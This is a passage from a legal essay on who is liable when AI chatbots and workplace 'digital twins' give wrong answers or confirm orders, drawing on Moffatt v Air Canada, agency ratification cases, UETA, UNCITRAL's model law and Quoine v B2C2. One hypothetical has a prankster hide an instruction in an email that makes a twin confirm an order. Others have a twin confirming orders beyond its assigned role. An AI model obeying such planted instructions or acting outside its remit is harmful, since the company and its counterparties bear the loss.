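Most of the difference comes from the kind of chatbot. Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about the airline's own fares on its own website. The airline wrote the fare rules and could have compared the chatbot's answers with them. The developer in Hangzhou had no special knowledge of a college in Yunnan and could not have prepared for every question. Lawyers interviewed for Zhejiang Legal Daily's *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026) thought the Hangzhou case was unusual because the chatbot was a general one and Liang had suffered no obvious loss. If the college had run the chatbot and the sibling had missed a deadline because of it, the claim would have looked much more like Moffatt's.

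This doesn't explain why the claim based on the promise failed, because whether the developer pays compensation is the developer's own business. That claim failed because nothing the developer had done made the offer believable. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had promised Moffatt $100,000 if it was wrong about the 90 days. Moffatt would probably still have recovered the difference in fares, but not the $100,000.

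Rivers treated the chatbot's answer as information about a policy. Moffatt had not named a legal theory, and Rivers analyzed the claim as negligent misrepresentation. If he had asked whether the chatbot made a contractual promise, he would have had to consider what the airline intended or appeared to intend, as the Hangzhou court did. *Moffatt* is therefore weak support for the view that a chatbot can commit a company to a deal, though people often cite it for that.

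The two decisions do seem to disagree about how to judge care. Rivers was quick to infer carelessness from a wrong answer that the company couldn't explain. The Hangzhou court accepted that some wrong answers are unavoidable and looked at what the developer had done to reduce them. A company with good test records might satisfy the Hangzhou court but not Rivers. Some of this difference may reflect the legal systems, since the Chinese court openly considered industrial policy, while Rivers considered only the seller and the customer. But some of it comes from the evidence, because the developer explained its precautions and Air Canada didn't.

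### Links to the correct text, and warnings

The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's answer to Moffatt linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada thought the link should have protected it. Rivers disagreed, because Moffatt had no reason to think the page was more trustworthy than the answer. People usually follow a link to learn more, and Moffatt already had a clear answer.

The same could happen to Tom if Maria's twin told him "Yes, 10 bar" and linked to a 40-page test report instead of quoting the line that gives 6 bar. Vendors who advertise that their twins cite sources should say whether the twins quote the relevant line or only link to the document.

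The Hangzhou chatbot displayed a warning that its content was for reference only and that users should check it carefully. This counted in the developer's favour, because warning users was part of the care it owed them. A warning can also have the separate effect of making it less reasonable to rely on an answer. A company might warn users properly and still be careless because it loaded an outdated file.

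Hinojosa argues that a standard disclaimer shouldn't protect a business whose chatbot speaks in its voice, because the business would be inviting customers to trust the chatbot and then blaming them for doing so. The argument is persuasive for general warnings. "AI can make mistakes" doesn't help a customer decide which of 20 answers to check, and people who use a chatbot every day stop noticing it. A specific warning deserves more weight, because a customer who has just read "This assistant can't offer discounts" has no good reason to believe the chatbot when it offers one, however official it looks.

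Warnings also don't protect the people a false statement is about. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a ruling by the Regional Court of Munich on 9 June 2026 about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had connected two Munich publishers with scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and held Google liable, describing the summaries as the company's "own statements".

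Heaton concludes that a business is responsible for whatever its AI tells customers. The ruling is narrower, because the publishers complained of damage to their reputations and were not trying to hold Google to a promise. They were in the same position as Hydrolevel, which lost sales because other people believed a false statement. The Hangzhou court might well have agreed with the result, since it stressed that Liang was claiming only economic loss and not injury to a personal right, a category that includes reputation in Chinese law. If Maria's twin falsely tells a customer that Tom faked a test result, a notice advising the customer to check the answer does little to protect Tom's reputation.

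### The UK statement on liability for AI harms

English law has no equivalent of *Moffatt*. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a person. The cost of litigation may be one reason. Counsel's *Chatbots duty of care* suggests that claims over a chatbot's careless statements may be impractical to litigate, and few people would hire a lawyer over a sum like Moffatt's.

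The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law is likely to apply to new technology, has tried to fill the gap. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its legal statement in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) dates the final version to 7 July 2026, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce's position had changed little since the draft. The statement isn't binding, though Morgan (2026), in *Who pays when AI gets it wrong?*, expects it to be influential. As Morgan also points out, it doesn't cover how AI affects contract formation, so it helps Tom more than the supplier.

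The taskforce thinks that a company can be liable for a chatbot's false statement if it held the chatbot out as communicating on its behalf, or stated or implied that the chatbot's answers were correct. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that a business may imply that it approves of the facilities on its website, and a court would then probably treat a chatbot's statements there as the business's own. This is close to Rivers's view. But someone who merely passes on an answer, labels it as AI output and has no knowledge or belief about it probably isn't responsible for its accuracy.

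Whether Maria has vouched for her twin's answer may depend on how she forwards it. If she sends it to a contractor with the note "This is what the AI came up with, I haven't looked at it", she has probably not vouched for it. If she sends it with "See below", the contractor may reasonably think she agrees. Enyo Law adds that a person might adopt an AI's statement as her own, depending on the facts.

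On carelessness, the taskforce's approach is closer to the Hangzhou court's. It would examine the design, testing and deployment decisions that allowed the false answer, as well as the answer itself. It rejects vicarious liability for the software itself, though not for an employee who uses AI wrongfully. Deceit would require that the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended somebody to believe it.

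A user's own carelessness can reduce the damages. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's example of a driver who knows the danger but follows an AI's route across soft tidal sands, then claims the cost of recovering the car. The taskforce expects courts to be less forgiving of commercial users. If Tom is an outside contractor and knows that a valve could burst at the wrong pressure, he can expect a court to ask why he didn't look up the rating before spending $60,000.

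### Where a workplace twin fits

A workplace twin is usually more like Air Canada's chatbot than the one in Hangzhou. Maria's employer would deploy it for a known purpose, give it the company's records and tell people which questions to ask. The employer could also test the twin on those questions before deployment, which the Hangzhou court thought was hardly possible with a general chatbot. If an outside contractor asks the twin for a pressure rating on the company's support page and gets a wrong answer, *Moffatt* is the better guide.

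The twin runs on a general language model, though, and people will ask it other things. A contractor might ask Maria's twin which college his daughter should apply to, or might argue with it about a valve until it offers to pay him $10,000 if it is wrong. The company did nothing to make either answer seem official, so the Hangzhou court's reasons apply fairly well to both.

The supplier's order falls between the two cases. He wants to enforce a commitment, as Liang did, but companies normally confirm orders. If the company connected the twin to its ordering system and told suppliers that the twin would confirm orders there, then it used the software to convey its own intention and showed that it was willing to be bound. Liang lacked those facts. If the supplier only found a twin that would answer questions about valves and got it to accept an order, he is not much better off than Liang, except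 that he can show a real loss.

Neither ruling supports a claim against Maria personally. Air Canada's chatbot didn't answer under an employee's name, and Rivers held the airline responsible because the website was the airline's. On that reasoning, a company is responsible for what a twin on its website says, whatever name is at the bottom of the answer. Lenny Rachitsky's position with Lennybot is different because he presents the twin to the public himself. *Moffatt* also offers Tom little support while he is Maria's colleague, because Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer, and Tom isn't a customer.

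## Ratification: the Kristensen text-message case and later approval of a twin's answer

Even if the twin's answer is not attributable to Maria when Tom receives it, she may ratify it later. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris concludes from fifteen Supreme Court cases that a principal who knows the material facts can ratify by approving what the agent did, trying to take advantage of it, or waiting too long to object. Someone whose twin answers dozens of questions a day is most likely to ratify by waiting too long.

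### Who sent the text, and for whom

On December 6, 2011, Flemming Kristensen received an unwanted text message offering him a loan of up to $5,000. The US Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids automated calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, and regulators count texts as calls. The message came from AC Referral, a business that found possible borrowers for others. It had bought lists of phone numbers and loaded them into a program that sent advertisements.

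Three payday lenders had agreements with LeadPile, which bought and sold the details of possible customers. LeadPile had a contract with Click Media, which paid thousands of businesses like AC Referral for each lead that ended in a loan. Kristensen sued LeadPile, Click Media and the lenders, but not AC Referral. On appeal he argued only that the defendants had ratified the texts by accepting the benefits without looking into how AC Referral worked.

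In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc* (2018), Judge Ikuta ruled against Kristensen. Under §4.03 of the Restatement, a person can ratify an act only if the actor was that person's agent or purported to be. AC Referral, which sent the texts, had no contract with LeadPile or the lenders and had never heard of them before the lawsuit, and the text didn't mention them. LeadPile and the lenders therefore couldn't ratify the texts, no matter how much business they gained from them.

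AC Referral was Click Media's agent, so Click Media could have ratified the texts, but it didn't know they were unlawful. Its contract allowed AC Referral to advertise by text and required it to obey the Act. Kristensen argued that Click Media should have checked whether the texts were lawful because it knew AC Referral advertised this way. Ikuta answered that advertising by text was commonplace, so knowing about it wasn't a "red flag" that gave Click Media a reason to look further.

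Suppose Maria's employer runs a general help bot that has read her files. The bot tells Tom that the valve can take 10 bar, and Maria is pleased that he didn't interrupt her. She hasn't ratified the answer, because the bot never purported to answer for her. A twin that signs its replies "Maria" is much closer to what §4.03 describes.

### Assent, timing and effect

Under §4.01, a principal can ratify by saying that she approves, or by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption that she does. In *Shyriaa Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds, Inc* (2019), the Ninth Circuit repeats the Restatement's example of a used-car dealer whose salesperson, who has no authority to make public statements, defames a competitor on television. The dealer ratifies the salesperson's conduct by congratulating him on the appearance.

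The dealer praised a particular broadcast, but courts are more cautious when it is unclear what the principal approved. DeMott describes a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*, in which an attorney settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and ran off with the money. The client got the same amount from a fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers. The other driver's insurer argued that the client had thereby ratified the settlement, but the court wouldn't accept this without more facts, since he hadn't stated in his paperwork with the fund that he was ratifying it. Similarly, a company that claims on its own insurance after a twin places a bad order hasn't obviously approved the order.

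A principal in the United States can ratify without telling anyone. DeMott points out that the third party might prove ratification from the principal's internal records, and twins produce many of these. If Maria clicks "approve" beside an order that her twin confirmed, the supplier may not learn of the click until a lawsuit, but he can still rely on it. He would have to show that she had the power to agree to the order for the company, since otherwise she couldn't ratify it on the company's behalf.

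Ratification applies retroactively to the original act (§4.02), which can give a principal an unfair advantage. Suppose the twin agrees on Monday to buy steel for the company at $100,000, with neither actual nor apparent authority. If the price rises to $130,000 by Friday, the company can ratify and save $30,000. If it falls to $70,000, the company can disown the order and buy elsewhere. DeMott compares this to an option, which its holder can use or ignore after seeing how the price moves.

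The Restatement therefore limits when a principal may ratify (§4.05). The steel supplier can withdraw at any time before the company ratifies. English law doesn't let him, because ratification there takes effect from the date of the original contract, before he withdrew. In the United States a principal also can't ratify after a change that would make it unfair to bind the third party. For example, if someone sells a house without the owner's permission and it burns down the next day, the owner can't approve the sale and demand the price.

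The supplier might prefer to ask the company whether it will ratify the deal. In Germany, a company that doesn't reply within two weeks is treated as having refused. By contrast, under North Carolina's model jury instruction, N.C.P.I.-Civil's *Agency* (2019), a principal who knows the facts and keeps quiet about a deal that may turn out to be profitable must reject the entire agreement within a reasonable time or be bound by it. The German rule provides a definite date, but the North Carolina rule is better for a supplier who has already started work.

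A principal must also ratify the whole of a transaction or none of it (§4.07). Maria's company can't accept the twin's price and reject its delivery date. If it ratifies the deal, it also becomes responsible for what the twin said to get it, including any false claim to the steel supplier that the company had already sold the finished parts.

A principal who ratifies an agent's unauthorised act normally gives up any claim against the agent for exceeding its authority. The Restatement makes an exception when the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. DeMott gives the example of an agent who lends out the principal's money without permission. The borrower goes bankrupt, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what he can. The agent is still liable to him. This exception could matter to an employee who, against instructions, gave a twin the power to place orders. If the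 company honours an order only because it can't do without the supplier, the ratification shouldn't release the employee from liability.

### How much the principal must know

Under the Restatement, a principal who ratifies an act without knowing the material facts isn't bound, unless she knew she lacked them and went ahead anyway (§4.06). Ikuta mentions the illustration of an agent who buys a chandelier without authority. The principal knows it came from an old building and approves the purchase without inspecting it. If the chandelier turns out to need expensive rewiring, the principal is still bound by the purchase.

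The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction seems to differ, because it requires the principal to have approved the act "while in possession of full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". Read literally, this would let the chandelier's buyer avoid being bound. The court's committee revised the instruction in March 2025, after both *Kristensen* and *Henderson*, but its comment cites only decisions from 1963 and 1974 and doesn't address a principal who approves an act knowing that they lack the facts.

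Suppose the supplier writes to Maria, "Your twin has confirmed our order, terms attached." She has authority to make such purchases, and she replies "Great, go ahead" without opening the attachment. Under the Restatement she has ratified the order, whatever its terms. A juror who followed the model instruction word for word would find that she hadn't. The Restatement's answer is better, because otherwise Maria could avoid being bound by not reading the terms. A model instruction is only a template, so the supplier's lawyer should ask the judge to add the Restatement's exception, which the instruction omits.

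It is harder to say when a principal has ignored a warning. In *Henderson*, USA Funds owned student loans and hired Navient to service them, and Navient hired debt collectors. Shyriaa Henderson said that the collectors used automatic diallers to call her on a number she had never given for her loans. Unlike AC Referral, they told borrowers whose loan they were calling about and took payments on USA Funds' behalf, so a jury could find that they had purported to act for it. USA Funds' audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 had found improper calls, yet it didn't object when Navient kept using the same collectors. Two of the three judges thought a jury could find that USA Funds either knew what the collectors were doing or was willfully ignorant of it.

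Judge Bybee dissented because the audits didn't show that the collectors had engaged in the unlawful combination of automatic dialling and numbers they had tracked down themselves. Some of the calls may have been wrong numbers. When USA Funds found a problem, it told Navient and asked for a correction. Bybee thought the majority was in effect imposing strict liability, meaning liability without fault. He seems right that the evidence was thin, although the majority decided only that the case should go to a jury.

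The two decisions still suggest a workable distinction for twins. Maria knows that language models sometimes get facts wrong. This resembles what Click Media knew about AC Referral, and probably doesn't oblige her to investigate each answer before approving it. But if last month's log showed that her twin had misread three pressure ratings, and she kept approving its answers unread, she would look more like USA Funds. If she had reported the three errors to the vendor and asked for a fix, Bybee would count that in her favour, though the majority might ask why she kept using the twin.

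### A wrong answer from Monday to Friday

Suppose Maria runs her own twin and has never told Tom to use it. On Monday it tells him the valve can take 10 bar. On Tuesday Maria receives a digest of 80 answers from the twin. On Wednesday she opens the answer it gave Tom and says nothing. On Friday he orders the valves. Assume for the moment that she could ratify a twin's answer.

| Day | Has she ratified the answer? | Is she estopped from disowning it? |
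|---|---|---|
| Monday | No, she doesn't know about it | No |
| Tuesday | No, she hasn't read it | Very unlikely |
| Wednesday | Probably not | No, Tom hasn't acted yet |
| Friday | Probably not | Possibly, but the rule fits Tom's purchase badly |

On Tuesday she has done nothing that anyone could take as approval, because leaving an email unopened isn't a decision to accept its contents. If she had instead replied "All fine" to the digest without opening it, she would have approved 80 listed answers knowing that she hadn't read them. A court could treat that like the chandelier, but after *Siener* it might also want a clearer sign that she meant to stand behind the answer to Tom. It's hard to predict how the court would decide.

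Estoppel requires only notice, which under the Restatement can mean having reason to know, but one unread line among 80 is poor evidence that the person had reason to know.

Whether Maria ratifies the answer when she reads it on Wednesday depends on what she notices. If she doesn't remember that her records list 6 bar, she is missing the most important fact. If she sees at once that the answer is wrong, she knows enough to ratify it, but she has only stayed silent. According to a comment in the Restatement, silence can show approval when the agent is likely to take it that way. For example, a salesman who reports an unusual deal and hears no objection will reasonably conclude that his boss is content. Maria's twin draws no conclusion from her silence, and neither does Tom, who doesn't know that she has read the answer.

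This difference between a twin and a human assistant makes ratification by silence less likely, but Maria's habits could remove it. If everyone on the team knows that she reads the log each evening and corrects mistakes by the next morning, Tom may hold off until Friday for that reason. He can then infer from her silence that she has checked the figure. She may have ratified the answer, and if she hasn't, §4.08 could stop her from denying that she did. That section applies when someone gives the impression that she has ratified and a third party reasonably relies on it to his detriment.

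Without such a habit, Tom's best argument on Friday is that Maria had two days to send him a one-line warning. She should have sent one, but estoppel under §2.05 fits Tom badly because he wasn't making a deal on Maria's account. Their employer may well want to discipline her for keeping quiet, but that would be for her own conduct, not the twin's.

Suppose the valves arrive and Maria fits 40 of them to a line that runs at 5 bar. She hasn't endorsed the 10 bar figure by doing this, because the valves belong to her employer and it makes sense to get some use out of them. But if the twin had ordered the valves itself, and the company knew this and kept them, using them would be strong evidence that the company had ratified the order. Maria would also find it harder to deny endorsing the figure if she had used the answer itself, by copying "10 bar" onto her own drawing.

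Or suppose she corrects only half of the answer. The twin told Tom that the valve can take 10 bar and 200°C. On Thursday Maria writes to him, "The temperature limit is 150, not 200," and doesn't mention the pressure. Tom can fairly assume that she read the whole answer and found nothing else wrong. This is worse for her than saying nothing, because he now has a message from Maria herself, sent before he ordered, and §4.08 could apply even if she never looked at the pressure figure.

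A partial correction works differently for an order. If the twin agreed to buy 200 valves at $300 and the company writes that it will take 100, the company hasn't ratified the order, because §4.07 doesn't allow it to ratify only part of a deal. The dealer can treat the message as a new offer and reject it.

### State Farm's computer

The person who knows that a twin's answer is wrong may not be the one who can stop it. The insurer State Farm had a similar problem in 1969. Alfred Bockhorst, of Kansas, had let his car insurance lapse in August. At about 12:45 a.m. on Saturday, October 4, he was in an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for the premium to State Farm's local agent, Richard Dame, and told him about the accident. Dame forwarded the cheque to the regional office without mentioning the accident or when he had received the payment.

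By Monday, Dame had told a claims adjuster about the accident, and the adjuster had told the claims superintendent. The superintendent doubted that Bockhorst was covered and raised the question with the division that handled policies. But the cheque was already going through that division's computer, which reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m. on October 4, about 44 minutes before the accident. State Farm posted the notice on October 10 and first told Bockhorst on November 18 that he wasn't covered.

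In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the Tenth Circuit ruled against State Farm on the ground of waiver. In Kansas, a party waives a right by intentionally giving it up with full knowledge of the facts, and Judge Murrah held that State Farm had waived its right to refuse to cover an accident that had already happened. People sometimes describe this kind of result as ratification, but the word does not appear in the opinion.

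To reach that result, Murrah first had to attribute the reinstatement to State Farm, which had blamed "the inexorable processes of a computer". He replied that a computer follows the information and directions people give it, and that employees' mistakes had caused the reinstatement. Dame, for instance, could have prevented it by mentioning the accident. Murrah then combined what different employees knew, because he thought each part of a company should answer for what "the other hand knows and does".

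The attribution is convincing, but the waiver is less so. Nobody at State Farm decided to insure Bockhorst for the accident. The claims staff knew about the accident and had doubts, while the computer issued the policy without any information about it. Murrah combined the staff's knowledge with the computer's output and called the result intentional. A jury following the Ninth Circuit's instruction, which requires a "conscious and affirmative decision", would have had trouble finding one.

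Ratification would have focused instead on the period after October 10, when State Farm had issued a policy, knew about the accident, and still had the premium. It could have written to Bockhorst the next day, but it waited more than five weeks and returned the money only later. That delay looks more like a choice than anything the computer did, though State Farm could have replied that its staff were still working out whether he was covered.

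If other courts follow Murrah, an employer is more exposed than Maria, who can be charged only with what she knows herself. Suppose one engineer knows that the company stopped making a pump, and a sales manager reads in the log that a twin has promised the pump to a customer. Neither knows enough to object, but a court could combine what they know and find that the company knew it had promised something it couldn't deliver.

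### Ratifying a tool's output or adopting it

The law firm Venable, in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, warns that a company may ratify an AI agent's unauthorised acts by leaving them unchallenged, though it notes that US courts haven't squarely decided how agency law applies to such systems. The warning fits poorly with the Restatement, which defines ratification as affirming an act "done by another". A program can't be an agent, because it can't agree to act for anyone. If it is only Maria's tool, then no one else acted. Its answer was either already her act or nobody's, and ratification doesn't apply in either case.

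*Kristensen* suggests a way around this in some cases. A program sent those texts too, but the court treated AC Referral, which had loaded the numbers and run the program, as the sender. In the same way, if Maria's employer runs a twin that answers in her name, the employer is the "other" whose act she may ratify. The same is true of a stranger who builds a twin of Maria without asking her and uses it to take orders on her behalf. If she hears the terms and keeps the money, the stranger's use of software shouldn't prevent ratification.

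That doesn't work when Maria runs the twin herself, but she can still adopt the answer as her own statement. Company law has a similar solution for contracts that founders sign before their company exists. The company can't ratify them, because it didn't exist when they were signed, but courts generally let it adopt them later, with effect from the date of adoption.

Evidence law has more detailed rules on adopting someone else's words. American courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its content is true. *Rule 801. Definitions That Apply to This Article; Exclusions from Hearsay*, in the Federal Rules of Evidence, exempts an opponent's own statements, including any that the opponent "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true" (801(d)(2)(B)). So if Maria forwards the twin's answer to a contractor with the words "This is right", he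 can use it against her as if she had written it. The rule defines a statement as a person's assertion, so the twin's answer may not have been a statement until she endorsed it.

*Adoptive Admissions*, a section of an evidence treatise, explains that merely possessing a document isn't enough to adopt it but that using it may be, and cites a company that adopted newspaper articles by reprinting them. Maria therefore hasn't adopted the digest just by having it in her inbox, but she may have adopted the figure she copied onto her drawing. The New York courts' guide, *Admission by Adopted Statement*, quotes a strict requirement that the party "fully" knew and understood the statement, which rules out an unread digest.

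The committee that drafted the federal rule was slightly more flexible. It thought a person would ordinarily have to know what a statement said to adopt it, but gave an exception: "X is a reliable person and knows what he is talking about." Richard Skellett's remark that he would hardly ever disagree with Digital Richard comes close to this. Because of that remark, a court might let a client use Digital Richard's answers against Skellett, even answers he had never seen. That wouldn't mean he had ratified them, since ratification requires him to approve something in particular.

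Silence can also count as adoption. The committee reasoned that people usually protest when someone says something untrue in their presence, so not protesting suggests agreement. It told courts to judge this by "probable human behavior". If the twin says in a meeting that Maria has approved a drawing, and Maria is there and doesn't object, it is fair to infer that she agrees. The inference is much weaker when she reads the same sentence alone at her desk among 79 others, because most people don't answer every line of a log.

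Adoption under the evidence rule has less legal effect than ratification. It lets a jury hear the statement, but Maria can still explain that she was mistaken, and the jury may believe her. It doesn't create a contract or prove carelessness. If Maria repeats or confirms the answer, she adopts it in a broader sense, which can support a claim against her, but only from that moment.

The order of events can therefore decide the case. Suppose Tom is an outside contractor, and on Wednesday Maria writes to him, without checking, that the twin's figure is right. If he orders on Friday, he doesn't need ratification, because he relied on Maria's own careless statement. If he had already ordered on Tuesday, her message came too late to cause his loss, so he would need to show that she ratified the answer with effect from Monday and that somebody was at fault in giving it. If Maria ran the twin herself,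 he would also have to persuade the court that software can be the "other" whose act she affirmed.

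## Statutes and cases that treat software as its user's tool

If a court won't treat Maria's twin as "another" whose act she can ratify, it can still treat the twin as a tool and its answer as the act of whoever was using it. This is the usual position in American law. DeMott derives it from the requirement that a principal or agent be a person, meaning someone who can hold legal rights and owe obligations. Because a company meets that requirement but a computer program doesn't, she concludes that a program is an instrumentality of its user, like a typewriter, calculator or fax machine.

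The tool rule can be harder on a user than employment law is on an employer. If a delivery driver takes the company van 40 miles out of his way to visit a friend and hits a cyclist, a court may find that he was on a "frolic" outside his job and that his employer doesn't have to pay. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is not like that driver, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction. If a supplier asks Maria's twin about a valve and the twin goes on to confirm an order, her employer can't argue that the twin was acting outside its job.

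Some scholars think this rule no longer suits software that composes its own answers. The rule also determines only whose output it was, so a contractor who relied on a wrong pressure rating would still have to prove fault.

### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and E-SIGN

The main American statute on the subject is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model text that every state except New York has enacted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without an individual's review. A generative twin fits this definition because Maria doesn't see its replies before they go out. The term is unfortunate because a program can't be an agent in agency law, and Kleinberger calls the same label in another uniform act "oxymoronic". But UETA's official comment describes an electronic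 agent as a machine and a tool of the person using it, so DeMott finds the statute consistent with the common law.

Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which a claimant can prove in any manner. The comment gives the example of a company that programs its computer to order goods when stock runs low. The purchase order is attributable to the company, just as if an employee had typed it. Once a record is attributed, its legal effect depends on its context and on any agreement between the parties.

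This works well for the stock computer, which has one obvious owner, but it helps less with a twin. Section 9 attributes the yes to Maria if it was her act, but she and her employer would dispute whether it was.

Section 14 is more useful to the supplier. It allows a contract to form between two electronic agents, or between an electronic agent and an individual, even if nobody on the automated side knew about it or reviewed the terms. Maria's employer therefore can't avoid the order just because no employee read the supplier's message. Ordinary contract law still decides whether the twin's "yes" was an acceptance and what the terms were.

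Section 10 deals with errors in transmissions between the parties. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo it if the software gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. He must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything he received, and not have benefited from it. Suppose the supplier means to quote $300 a part but types $30, and Maria's twin accepts at once. He could use this rule, but not if the twin had repeated the price and asked him to confirm it. The section gives the employer no equivalent right to undo its own twin's mistakes, and leaves those to the general law of mistake and the parties' contract.

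The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because an electronic agent helped to form it. This rule applies only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", so a claimant must first establish attribution under some other law.

UETA assumes that an electronic agent can act only within its preset programming, but its comment acknowledges that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously. The comment leaves courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. A judge therefore has some room to treat a twin differently from a stock computer, but no guidance on how to do so.

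### The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a more recent template in July 2024. It covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review, including "non-deterministic" systems, which may give different outputs for the same input. A twin built on a language model is usually non-deterministic. In the published text and guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will. It avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" in case they suggested otherwise.

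Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on their own procedure for attribution. Maria's employer and the supplier could agree, for instance, that a confirmation counts only if it carries a purchase order number. If they haven't agreed on a procedure, a court attributes an action to the person who "uses the system for that purpose". It can't refuse attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

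Under the guide, the user is the person with the strongest link to the action. A court might consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the particular action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and how the parties or others in their trade usually do business. The user doesn't need to have known what the system was doing. For a twin, this test is better than UETA's because a court at least knows what evidence to look for.

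Maria's employer might object that it used the twin to answer technical questions, not to confirm orders, and so did not use it "for that purpose". The wording gives the objection some support, but accepting it would often defeat the rule on unexpected outcomes, since a company can nearly always say that it had no such purpose. A court would do better to attribute the message to the employer and then ask whether the supplier could reasonably treat it as an acceptance.

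Even when a message is attributed to the user, Article 8 prevents the other party from relying on it if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose a supplier offers 100 parts at $300 each, and the twin replies by confirming 10,000. The supplier should realise that something has gone wrong, because a $30,000 order has become a $3 million one. If the twin had confirmed 120 parts when the company wanted 100, the supplier would have had no reason for suspicion, and the company would have to take the extra 20.

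The same article covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. If a prankster hid an instruction in an email that made the twin confirm the 120 parts, the company would still bear the risk as long as the supplier couldn't have known about the interference.

It is harder to say what a company can reasonably expect from a language model, which is known to make mistakes. UNCITRAL's guide focuses on the particular action, and during the drafting delegates described unexpected actions as those that would have led the party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. The company may have expected occasional errors without expecting to buy 10,000 parts, though the supplier might argue that a company that deploys a language model should expect anything.

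Article 8 is optional because some participants in the drafting thought that existing contract law was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. The model law itself has no force until a legislature enacts it, and no state appears to have done so. The enactments listed for 2025 all concern older model laws (UNCITRAL, 2026), and the status table, updated on 1 September, has no column for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026). The Commonwealth adopted a Model Law on Digital Trade in September 2025, partly to help its members enact UNCITRAL's newer texts. However, Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* notes that Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, from 1996.

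Companies can put similar rules in their contracts without waiting for legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of such terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them.

### Quoine v. B2C2: ether at 250 times the market price

Article 8 depends partly on what a party knew, which is hard to establish when software made the deal. UNCITRAL considered a rule for determining a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which that person put it into operation. It dropped the idea and left the matter to judges, and the leading decision is from Singapore.

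B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's platform, using software that normally set prices from the other orders there. One of B2C2's founders, who wrote the software, had also given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for times when there were too few orders to work from. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems cut off the supply of new orders. The platform then classified some customers who had borrowed to trade as having too little security for their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. This was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin.

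B2C2 received more than 3,000 bitcoin for about 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although its terms described completed orders as irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void because the customers had made a mistake that B2C2 had known about.

According to Kingsley Napley, the trial court accepted that the customers had mistakenly believed the platform would have safeguards against such trades. But the law of unilateral mistake, where only one side is wrong, also depends on what the other side knew, and nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when its software made them. The trial judge therefore looked at what the programmer had known when he wrote the software.

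In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that they asked whether he had known, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he had acted to take advantage of that. They considered his knowledge not only at the time of programming but up to the moment of the contract. The programmer had wanted to protect B2C2 if the market became illiquid, and hadn't foreseen what happened. The court held Quoine liable for breach of contract.

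The majority thought Quoine's defence had a second weakness, because the customers had been mistaken about how the platform worked rather than about a term of the trades. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) describes the original fault in Quoine's software as a "catastrophic error in logic", so the judges' reluctance to let Quoine escape the consequences is unsurprising.

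Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. He had no doubt that such a trader would have seen a fundamental error at once.

### Whose knowledge counts for a twin

The majority's approach relies on the software being deterministic, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) also emphasises. B2C2's program would always produce the same output from the same input. One man had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin, so his intentions were a fair substitute for those of someone trading by hand. Nobody chooses a digital twin's particular reply the way he chose that price.

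A twin can also have several people in the programmer's position. This matters to the supplier who typed $30 instead of $300 if section 10 of UETA doesn't help him. A vendor's engineers wrote the twin's software, but they have never heard of the part. Maria knows that her company has paid about $300 for years, but she only supplied her records. An administrator at her company told the twin to accept any quote under $350 without considering typing errors.

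The administrator seems the best match for B2C2's programmer, because Kingsley Napley describes the trial court as looking to whoever wrote the relevant part of the software. The vendor's engineers are too far removed from the deal. But if only the administrator's knowledge counts, the company could probably keep its bargain at $30. If Maria had read the quote herself, the company couldn't have kept it, because she would have recognised the mistake and courts don't usually let a buyer take advantage of an offer it knows to be a mistake.

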